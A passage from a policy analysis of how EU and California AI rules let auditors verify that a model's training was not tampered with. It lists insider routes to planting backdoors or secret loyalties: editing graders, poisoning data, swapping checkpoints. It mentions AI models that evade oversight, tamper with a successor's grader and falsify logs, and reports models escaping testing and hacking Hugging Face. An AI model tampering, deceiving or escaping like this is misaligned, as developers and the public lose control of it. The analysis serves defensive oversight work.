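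Two other passages mention examining training data. Measure 3.1 lists a review for poisoning or tampering as one of several ways to gather information about a risk, so a provider may choose other methods. Under Appendix 3.4, a model's evaluators, including independent external ones, receive relevant training data where appropriate, so an outsider could read some of it. But the evaluators' task is to measure the model's risks, and they would have no reason to verify that the data they received was complete.

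### Code, graders and checkpoints

The Code protects the different parts of the training process unevenly.

| Artifact | Relevant measures | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Check for indications of tampering | Add files after the check, or files that look harmless |
| Code and settings | Security review of software interfaces with access to the weights | Add a line that gives chosen documents more influence |
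| Graders | None that mentions them | Change what a grader rewards |
| Checkpoints | Register of storage locations, encryption, access limits | Replace a checkpoint with authorised access |

The security requirements focus most on model weights. Appendix 4.2 requires a secure register of all devices and locations where the provider stores the parameters of an unreleased model. This presumably includes checkpoints, since the security measures apply throughout a model's life, including development. An auditor could use the register to look for undeclared copies, such as a checkpoint on a cluster not listed in the declaration.

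The register only has to record where the weights are. If someone replaced a checkpoint with an altered one in the same folder, every entry would still be correct. IAPS recommends that developers sign their checkpoints and verify where each one came from at every stage, which would reveal such a swap. Adding a hash to each register entry would be a small step towards this.

Most of the other protections for weights are meant to prevent copying. But Appendix 4.3 requires the provider to authorise each person and program that has access, and to review these permissions at least every six months. An auditor could use the list of permissions to find out who could have altered a checkpoint.

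The background checks cover people with read or write access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that control this access. Someone who assembles a dataset or writes the instructions for a grader may have neither kind of access but can still change what the model learns.

The software review in Appendix 4.3 looks for vulnerabilities and data leaks, and a line of code that raises the learning rate for certain documents is neither. Graders get the least protection. A small separate model that a provider uses to score answers would probably not qualify as a model with systemic risk, so even the protections for model weights would not apply to it.

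Lawyers could argue that the Code requires more than these specific measures. On a narrow reading, Commitment 6 covers only theft and unauthorised access or release, so it does not cover an engineer who edits a grader with valid permission. But Appendix 4.4 is meant to reduce sabotage of "model training and use", and on a broader reading this includes editing a grader, since that can sabotage training. The appendix's measures are also only a minimum, and providers must do whatever is appropriate to meet their Security Goal.

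The broad reading seems better. Checking data for tampering does not prevent theft, so the measure would be pointless if the commitment covered only theft and access. A provider could still object that "sabotage" means damaging a model. IAPS itself uses the word for attacks that make a model less capable, and calls the insertion of backdoors or loyalties "subversion". The Code does not define "sabotage", whereas SB 53 expressly mentions unauthorised modification of weights.

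### How far a provider may deviate

Measure 6.2 lets providers replace any of the listed security measures, for example because of how their organisation works, if the alternative achieves the same objective. They must justify the replacement in the Model Report. For the data check, the objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage by an unspecified amount.

Some replacements would be improvements. A provider might stop scanning its data and instead require two people to approve every change to a dataset. An auditor would probably prefer this, because approvals leave a record of who did what. But a provider could argue that its general access controls already reduce the risk enough. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that argument based on a written justification.

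Providers may also phase in the security measures as a model becomes more capable. This is a sensible way to prevent theft, since a half-trained model is worth less to a thief, but it is a riskier way to prevent tampering, because documents planted early in training can affect the finished model.

The exemption from Commitment 6 has a similar problem. A provider does not have to apply any of these security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Thieves would have little reason to steal such a model, but an insider could still have good cause to tamper with it. Companies often use smaller, cheaper models for routine work such as sorting job applications or answering customers, and a hidden bias in one of them could affect many people.

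Following the Code does not prove that a provider's security is adequate under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code creates a presumption of conformity. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) says that the Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, although providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. The second view fits the Code's statement that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore question a provider that had carried out every listed measure but left its graders unprotected.

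### Who provides assurance

Appendix 4.5 requires providers to obtain assurance that their security works, but it requires independent external reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The provider initially judges this itself, and a large developer could easily conclude that its own security team is good enough. Any external reviewers' report goes into the Model Report, subject to confidentiality agreements.

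To test its protection against insiders, the provider carries out "periodic personnel integrity testing". The Code does not explain the term, which could mean a questionnaire or a staged attempt to bribe an employee. IAPS proposes a test more relevant to training, in which a company plants known malicious samples and checks whether its filters catch them. Similarly, a provider could have a trusted employee make an unapproved change to a grader and check whether anyone notices.

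Commitment 8 covers assurance about risk management as a whole. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, where it sees the greatest need for clarification. The measure divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

| Role | Task | Who could hold it at a large provider |
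|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company manages risk | A risk or audit committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks themselves | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and monitor it | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Report to the board, or another independent body, on whether risk management is adequate | The head of internal audit, with external help as appropriate |

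This division could help against a rogue head of research, because the people who check that person's work report to the board. It would help less against a founder who controls the board. External assurance is required only "as appropriate", so a provider could rely entirely on its own employees, whose conclusions would not be attestations.

This assurance also has a different subject from process integrity. Like a certificate, it can confirm that a procedure is adequate even when staff have skipped it. The yearly Framework assessment in Measure 1.3 covers such lapses, since the provider must record any cases in which it did not follow its Framework, and why. But the provider carries out this assessment itself, and the Framework describes its measures only at a high level.

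*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors could fill the assurance role more thoroughly. For reasonable assurance, they would examine records of where training data came from and how the developer transformed it, logs of what the filters removed, and the full change history of training code and configuration files. They would search that history for undocumented changes that could introduce backdoors. They would also verify cryptographically that the model on the market is the one that passed the safety evaluations.

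The list of evidence in Gomez and colleagues' paper comes closer to the eight requirements than anything in the Code. It has no separate entry for graders, although the change history would include graders written in code. The researchers also suggest ways to protect trade secrets, such as letting auditors see the most sensitive material only in a secure room with no outside network connection. A provider could adopt all of this under Commitment 8, but the Code does not require it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered governance and organisational controls.

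### Concentration of power

A model that is secretly loyal to one person could help that person gain power over others. The Code mentions this kind of risk but treats it as less central than four other risks.

One of the two ways providers identify systemic risks is to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which of them are systemic. Providers must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include "risks from concentration of power". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

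Second, providers must always assess the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that these four are a minimum.

The Code does not explain why concentration of power is not among the specified risks. It states only that the choice took account of international approaches and the nature and sources of the risks. One reason is probably that the risk is hard to measure. For each specified risk, providers have to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They can test whether a model can break into a computer network, but concentration of power depends largely on whom the model serves, which a capability test does not reveal.

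A provider therefore has to consider the risk of concentration of power and describe in its Model Report how it identified risks. But if it concludes that this risk is not systemic for its model, it does not have to develop scenarios for it, run evaluations or decide how much risk is acceptable. The executives who approve this conclusion could be the people who would benefit from a model loyal to them.

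The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can copy, listed concentration of power among its examples of risks to review. The November version still covers the five broad types of risk but no longer gives those examples, so in practice a company that used it might never discuss concentration of power.

Evaluators might still find a secret loyalty while testing for the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation fits best, because it includes covertly influencing large populations or important decision-makers. A model that plants vulnerabilities in its users' software could raise the risk of cyberattacks. Loss of control fits less well, since a loyal model may be entirely under one person's control. In each case the evaluators would be looking for the loyalty's effects, and a loyalty activated by a password may have none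 during testing.

If the Code did specify concentration of power as a risk, a provider would have to work out how its model could come to serve a hidden interest. One obvious way is for a senior manager to edit a grader, and the provider could hardly justify calling the risk acceptable without explaining what prevents this.

### The chapter against the eight requirements

The table uses the same ratings as before. It assumes that a provider follows the chapter fully and truthfully, that the model is not exempt from the security measures, and that an auditor obtains the full Model Report and its supporting records.

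| Requirement | What the chapter provides | What an auditor would still need | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | High-level account of development, versions on the market or in internal use, plans for the next six months | A list of all training runs | Partly |
| Inputs | High-level account of the data, some check for tampering | A manifest with hashes, proportions and training order; the results of the check | Partly |
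| Code and settings | High-level account of the training method, detailed description of the architecture | Code version, configuration, libraries, random seeds | Barely |
| Feedback | A specification of intended behaviour | Every version of the graders and their instructions; attempts and scores | Partly |
| Lineage | A register of where weights are stored | Hashes that connect every checkpoint to the next | Barely |
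| Authorisation | A list of who may access the weights, background checks, an account of the decision to release | Signed approvals for changes to data, code and graders; access logs | Partly |
| Timing of records | Dated reports that the AI Office holds, outline of future development | Records sealed before and during training | Partly |
| Access to evidence | Full report for the AI Office, more on request; some access for external evaluators | The right to choose and test training records, interview staff and replay steps | Partly |

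Authorisation is the clearest improvement on the summary and the form, neither of which required anything about who could alter a model. Its rating is still generous, because permission to open a file is different from approval of a particular change. If a checkpoint had changed, an auditor could use the access list to see who could have changed it, but would need signed approvals or detailed logs to find out who did and whether anyone had approved it.

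## California's SB 53

The EU's Code requires providers to control who can access a model's weights. California's SB 53 goes further on one point by requiring large developers to describe how they stop insiders from altering unreleased weights without authorisation. It requires much less disclosure about the rest of the training process than the EU documents do.

### What developers have to write

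The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes how the developer approaches ten topics.

| Topic | What an auditor could learn about training |
|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Whether the developer follows a standard that covers training records |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Nothing |
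| Measures to reduce catastrophic risk | Controls on training, if the developer counts them among these measures |
| Reviews before release or extensive internal use | How the developer approves the finished model |
| Use of third-party assessors | Whether outsiders examine anything besides the finished model |
| Updates to the framework | How much a model has to change before the developer publishes a new report on it |
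| Security of unreleased weights | How the developer prevents unauthorised changes |
| Critical safety incidents | How the developer would notice harmful tampering and respond |
| Internal governance | How the developer makes sure that staff follow the framework |
| Risks from internal use | How the developer guards against a model that evades oversight |

The developer decides how much to write on each topic, so it could cover the security of weights in ten pages or two sentences.

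The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model. It has seven basic items, most of which a customer could probably find in the company's advertising: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Large developers add four summaries to the report, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps the developer took to follow its framework for that model. The last summary could help an auditor if the framework contained controls on training. For example, if the framework required two people to approve every change to a grader, the report should summarise how the developer applied that rule.

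Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. These summaries are confidential, but they may cover a risk to process integrity. If a developer uses one model to help train the next, a model that evades oversight could tamper with its successor.

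Incident reports are short and contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the Office will report to the Legislature and the governor every year, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, so a reader could not tell which model an incident concerned.

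A developer does not have to disclose its training data, training method, compute or code in any of these documents. This fits the law's purpose, because evaluators can test whether a model could help someone build a weapon even if they do not know how the developer trained it.

### Counting compute without reporting it

Developers do have to work out how much compute they used, because SB 53 applies only above 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. For example, a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

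A company near the threshold therefore needs compute records for every stage, and an auditor could search those records for undeclared runs. But a developer that used 5 × 10^26 operations for pre-training alone is far above the threshold and does not need to count the other stages. SB 53 does not require any developer to publish its total or to keep the records used to calculate it.

Even a published compute total would do little to reveal a small fine-tune, because the fine-tune would add too little to the total to be noticeable. The same is true of the compute figure in the EU's documentation form.

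A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer unless it used the threshold amount of compute itself. Below that threshold, it has no duties under SB 53, even if one of its engineers adds a backdoor during the fine-tuning.

California may eventually adopt a threshold that outsiders can check. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify which companies and models the law covers. The Legislature would still have to adopt any new definition, but one that outsiders could verify would give developers a reason to keep better compute records.

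### What counts as an unauthorised modification

The framework's topic on weight security covers "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording clearly applies to an engineer who replaces a checkpoint without permission, but how it applies to other kinds of tampering is less clear.

Training itself modifies the weights, so it is unclear whether poisoning a dataset counts as unauthorised modification. An insider who does this never changes the weights directly, because the developer's own authorised training program does. On a narrow reading, the developer only has to describe how it protects the weight files. On a broad reading, an update based on unapproved data is also an unauthorised modification, so the description should cover data, code and graders too.

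The narrow reading seems closer to the text. The topic concerns "cybersecurity practices", and the law pairs modification with transfer, which suggests that legislators were thinking of people who break into or misuse file storage. But a developer may use the broad reading, and has good reason to if it wants to show that it takes tampering seriously.

"Unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could refer to models that are not yet on the market, or to weights that the developer has not published. The second meaning would protect a model for as long as customers use it only through the developer's servers. That meaning makes more sense, because the weights of such a model are just as valuable to a thief after the launch.

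SB 53 does not define "unauthorized", so the hardest case is a modification ordered by the company's leadership. If the chief executive has the final say over the company's models, an order to make a model favour the chief executive's interests could count as authorisation. The modification would then fall outside both the framework topic and the law's rules on incidents.

A reasonable argument against this is that a company's officers act on its behalf and normally have no authority to use its property secretly for themselves. An executive who hides a change from the board therefore probably lacks the board's permission. The argument fails if the board agrees to the change or the executive controls the board.

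A developer could avoid the problem by stating in its framework who can approve changes to weights, data and graders, and by requiring more than one person to approve each change. An executive who bypassed that rule would put the company in breach of its own framework, whatever "unauthorized" means.

### Tampering that nobody has to report

SB 53 treats unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a developer discovers a backdoor that an engineer planted six months earlier, and removes it before anyone uses it, the developer does not have to report it. The developer might not have to report the backdoor even if criminals had used it to steal $200 million, because theft alone causes no death or bodily injury and the amount is below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

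Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, shows that any unauthorised access to weights, or any modification or theft of them, would have counted as an incident. A developer would have had to report the unused backdoor within 15 days of discovering that someone had altered the weights.

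The legislators narrowed that definition by applying the injury test to both access and modification. Without the test, it would have covered an employee who opened a folder of weights by mistake, and many such reports could have made the serious ones harder to find. The legislators could have avoided this by excluding only harmless access, which would have kept deliberate modification in the definition whether or not it caused injury.

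The law is stricter when the insider is an AI system than when it is a person. Developers must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring. This applies even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might have to report a model that secretly edited its successor's grader and falsified the logs, but not an engineer who did the same.

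This rule might also apply to a model with a secret loyalty. A model that serves a rogue engineer and deceives the company's monitors is using deception against its developer. This is less clear if the model serves the chief executive, who may have approved the deception on the developer's behalf.

### Would a hidden loyalty be a catastrophic risk?

Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a developer has to assess. The harm must be large and come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three kinds of things. The table applies these conditions to four possible loyalties.

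| What the loyal model does | Does the risk fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| Steers millions of users towards one politician | No, unless this leads to mass casualties or major property damage |
| Weakens the software of 10,000 companies, which lose $200,000 each in separate attacks | Doubtful, because the $2 billion in losses does not come from a single incident |
| Gives the person it serves expert help with a biological weapon | Yes, if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are a foreseeable result |
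| Carries out a cyberattack under that person's close direction, causing $2 billion in damage | Doubtful, because a human supervises the attack |

The 8 July 2025 version of the bill would have covered the second case better because it counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A loyalty is likely to work as a scheme, through many small favours that add up.

The fourth case shows that the definition fits disobedient models better than obedient ones. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack may not count if the person the model secretly serves supervises it closely. A prosecutor could argue that secret direction by a criminal is not "meaningful" oversight.

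The definition also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A model that follows someone else's hidden instructions while pretending to work for its user arguably evades that user's control, even if its developer is complicit. This is probably the best legal argument that the definition includes secret loyalties, but the definition still requires mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

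Implanting a loyalty is therefore not a catastrophic risk in itself. It may raise the chance of one, so a careful developer would include it in its assessments. A developer that left it out could argue that the risk was not foreseeable, or that the loyalty's effects would be political.

### Promises that become binding

A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. This is probably SB 53's most useful feature for process integrity. If a developer promised to keep signed records of every change to its training code, failing to keep them would violate state law. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, is voluntary.

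The same feature gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that publishes a strict rule on graders risks a penalty whenever an employee forgets it, while a competitor with a vaguer framework does not. A company can also drop an inconvenient rule, but it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of any material modification, so outsiders would at least see that the rule was gone.

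SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. It does not cover statements about training in general, so a false claim that a model learned only from licensed books would break the rule only if it concerned catastrophic risk or the framework.

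Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a junior engineer tampered with a model and nobody else knew, the company might not break the law by wrongly reporting that it had followed its security rules. An executive who ordered the tampering and then approved the same report would struggle to claim good faith.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no penalty for smaller ones that don't publish a basic transparency report or report incidents, though they must do both.

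Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer may well redact its description of how it protects its weights, since that could help an attacker. An auditor who later obtained the full version could read the description, but the duty to keep records covers only the redacted information, so the developer could delete its access logs and old checkpoints the day after release.

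### Who can safely report tampering

A colleague who saw something odd may be the best source of evidence against a careful insider. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people within the company. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53.

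Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who protects model weights would probably qualify, but someone who cleans training data and notices 250 strange documents might not.

The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the incident-reporting rules do. Its definition includes unauthorised changes to model weights that cause property damage. An employee who manages that risk can therefore qualify for protection, even though the company would not have to report the incident.

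Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed which employees its whistleblower protections cover. The title overstates the problem, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations of the law. But training a loyalty into a model may not break any specific law, so the general law may not protect an employee who reports it. A framework with clear rules on training would help here too, because an employee could then report a breach of the framework.

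Contractors lost their protection in September 2025. SB 53 therefore does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 11 September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025). An auditor who found signs of tampering and told the attorney general would have to rely on other laws or on their contract.

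### The audit duty that lawmakers removed

California has twice considered making developers hire independent auditors. SB 1047, a broader bill also by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required audits of compliance with its safety rules. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report recommended both transparency and third-party assessment.

SB 53 did not require audits when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The committee added an audit requirement and approved the bill 9 to 0, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee's analysis compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

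From 2030, each large developer would have hired an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety and security protocol, an earlier name for the framework. The auditor would also have listed any passages too unclear to check. The developer would have had to provide everything it produced to comply with the law, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit.

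The audit team would have included at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. The auditor would have had to send the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its own protocol, not the integrity of the training process. If the protocol had no rules on graders, the auditor would have had nothing to check about them. A company could also have "substantially" followed its protocol despite a single lapse that let an insider alter a model.

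It would still have helped. The protocol had to cover how unreleased weights were protected from unauthorised modification, so an auditor could have asked for access logs and compared them with the company's rules. The review of unclear passages would have pushed companies towards commitments that two auditors could check and reach the same conclusion about, much as the IAASB requires of audit criteria. Auditors would also have gained experience inside these companies, which they would need before attempting harder work.

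The legislators removed the clause in the amendments of 5 September 2025. They also made other changes that affect an auditor.

| Subject | July 2025 bill, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Level of detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Whether outsiders can reproduce risk assessments | The developer describes this | No such topic |
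| Unauthorised changes to weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Contractors who report problems | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

According to the committee's September analysis, the bill was narrowed by its authors to address opposition concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

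Opponents of audits had a serious point. Commenters on the experts' draft report had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and that the field lacked standards. The committee tried to address this by delaying the audit requirement until 2030, so that a market for audits could develop. Removing the clause eliminated the guaranteed demand that might have created that market.

Anthropic supported the final bill and told legislators that SB 53 implements the experts' principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. Disclosure lets outsiders verify some things, such as whether a company published a risk assessment it had promised, but not how the company trained its model.

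### SB 53 in its first year

In its letter, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already do. It pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it evaluates and reduces risks, and to the system cards it publishes with its models. SB 53 lets developers put their transparency report in a system card. Some system cards may describe training in more detail than the law requires, but a developer can leave that extra detail out of its next card without violating SB 53.

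In the most prominent dispute so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to, including on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation in September. The accusation is not an official finding, but it shows that outsiders can find gaps by comparing a company's public promises with its publications. That comparison would not reveal that an engineer had skipped an internal approval.

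OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53's incident reporting rules did not cover the hack, which Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, the same test that excludes most tampering with weights. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

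The state did not plan for much technical investigation. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Department of Justice estimated its costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, to pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a single AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so the full $2 million would cover two at most.

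California's approach has spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If California accepted a one-sentence account of how a developer protects its weights, companies would have little reason to write more for other states.

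### California's separate training-data law

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. It covers releases since the start of 2022. The law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

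The summary covers 12 topics. Developers give the sources or owners of their datasets, the kinds and rough number of data points, and the data's purpose. They state whether they bought or licensed data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. They also explain how and why they cleaned the data, and state whether they used synthetic data and when they collected and first used the data.

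The date of first use could help an auditor. If a developer reported first using a dataset in May, but the training logs showed the same files in March, someone either made a mistake or used the data earlier than declared. The law also requires a new summary when retraining or fine-tuning materially changes a system's functionality or performance. A backdoor that stays dormant until someone enters a password would probably not appear to change either.

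In practice, the summaries can be very broad. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together, groups the data into categories such as public material, data from partners and data from users, and dates the start of its data collection to about 2018. An auditor could not tell from it which data went into a particular model.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013 in December 2025. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and taking its property. It also considers the law too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

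In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 for xAI while the case continues. Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, notes that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

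xAI objects to publishing even a general account of its sources, arguing that a partial account could show rivals what data to collect. This objection would be much stronger against a law that made developers publish a manifest of every training file. Showing the manifest to an auditor in confidence would reveal far less to competitors.

### SB 53 against the eight requirements

The ratings mean the same as in the earlier tables. They assume that a large frontier developer covers every topic truthfully and the auditor sees the unredacted documents and the confidential summaries.

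| Requirement | What SB 53 provides | What an auditor would still need | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A compute count that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but that developers do not have to disclose | A list of all training runs, the starting weights, the hash of the released weights | Barely |
| Inputs | Nothing | A manifest with hashes, filters, proportions and training order | No |
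| Code and settings | Nothing | Code version, configuration, libraries, random seeds | No |
| Feedback | Nothing | Every version of the graders and their instructions; attempts and scores | No |
| Lineage | A description of how the developer protects unreleased weights | Hashes that connect every checkpoint to the next | Barely |
| Authorisation | A description of safeguards against unauthorised changes, and of internal governance | Signed approvals, access logs | Barely |
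| Timing of records | A public framework, with a justification for each material change | Records sealed before and during training | Barely |
| Access to evidence | A description of how the developer uses third-party assessors | The right to choose and test records, interview staff and replay steps | Barely |

SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to name the people who approve changes to data, code and graders. A general statement that the developer restricts access to weights would be enough to cover the topic. If a framework did name those people, SB 53 would hold the developer to those approval rules, and authorisation could be rated "partly".

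A developer's AB 2013 summary would raise the rating for inputs to "partly" if it gave each dataset's source and date of first use. A summary as broad as OpenAI's would raise it only to "barely".

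## What regulators and outside assessors can demand beyond the forms

The EU AI Act requires providers to document certain things about their models. It also lets the European Commission demand further information, such as the logs behind a provider's description of its training, and examine the model itself. The AI Office does most of this work for the Commission. An independent auditor has none of these powers unless the Commission appoints them as an expert.

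### Requests for information

Under the current text of Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it drew up under Articles 53 and 55. The Commission may also ask for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

The Commission's power to ask for additional information could cover training logs, which an official would need to check the provider's description of its training. The wording would allow a request for run logs, a list of datasets or the change history of a grader, as long as the Commission could name the duty it was checking.

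A provider might object that file-level records are not "necessary" to check the description the law requires, because that description is fairly general and can be accurate even if it omits a few hundred files. The objection is weaker for models with systemic risk. Their providers must also reduce that risk and protect the model's cybersecurity, and the Commission could hardly check their protection against sabotage without seeing some training records.

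Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

The Commission has to specify the information it wants, so it can't ask for the log of a fine-tune it has never heard of. It could instead ask for a list of every training run that contributed to the released weights. That list would be a fuller declaration than the documentation form requires, and a provider that left out a run would have given an incomplete answer. The provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for it.

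The AI Office's policy of not checking training data work by work should not rule out such requests. Recital 108 of the Act applies that policy to copyright, and a search for planted files would have a different purpose.

### Evaluations and access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The office may do this to assess compliance when the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate EU-level risks from models with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

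The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, is more specific about what "access" can mean. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with it. It may extend to every level of access the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

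Evaluators with this access could look inside the model for a secret loyalty, which the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment could not do. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help if the person who planted the loyalty could otherwise read those logs.

The regulation does not mention training records, though. The infrastructure that hosts a model for customers may be separate from the cluster that trained it. "Source code" could mean only the code that runs the model, although it seems natural to include the training code, since a compliance evaluation may concern how the provider trained the model. The list of access types is open-ended, but the provider only has to give access to elements "of the general-purpose AI model", and a company could argue that a log of a past training run is not an element of the model.

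The table gives a reading of both articles for the artifacts an auditor would want.

| Artifact | Does the law make the provider create or keep it? | Could the Commission obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the training process | Yes | Yes, under Article 91 |
| List of all training runs | No | Probably, as an answer under Article 91 |
| Training logs and signed approvals | No | Probably, under Article 91, if they exist |
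| Instructions to graders | No | Probably, under Article 91, if they exist |
| Training code, including graders made of code | No | Probably, as source code under Article 92 |
| Released weights | No, but the provider needs them to run the model | Yes, under Article 92 |
| Earlier checkpoints | No | Arguably, under Article 92, if they exist |
| Training data files | No | Arguably, under either article, if they exist |

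Even with everything in the table, evaluators might not be able to replay a training step. They would need suitable hardware, and the regulation does not expressly entitle them to use the provider's training cluster. They could argue that employee-level access includes using the cluster.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate security, and the provider may object to an expert who does not meet the criteria. This is the closest the AI Act comes to an outside audit of training, but the experts would work for the Commission, so customers and the public might never see their conclusions.

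### When the records no longer exist

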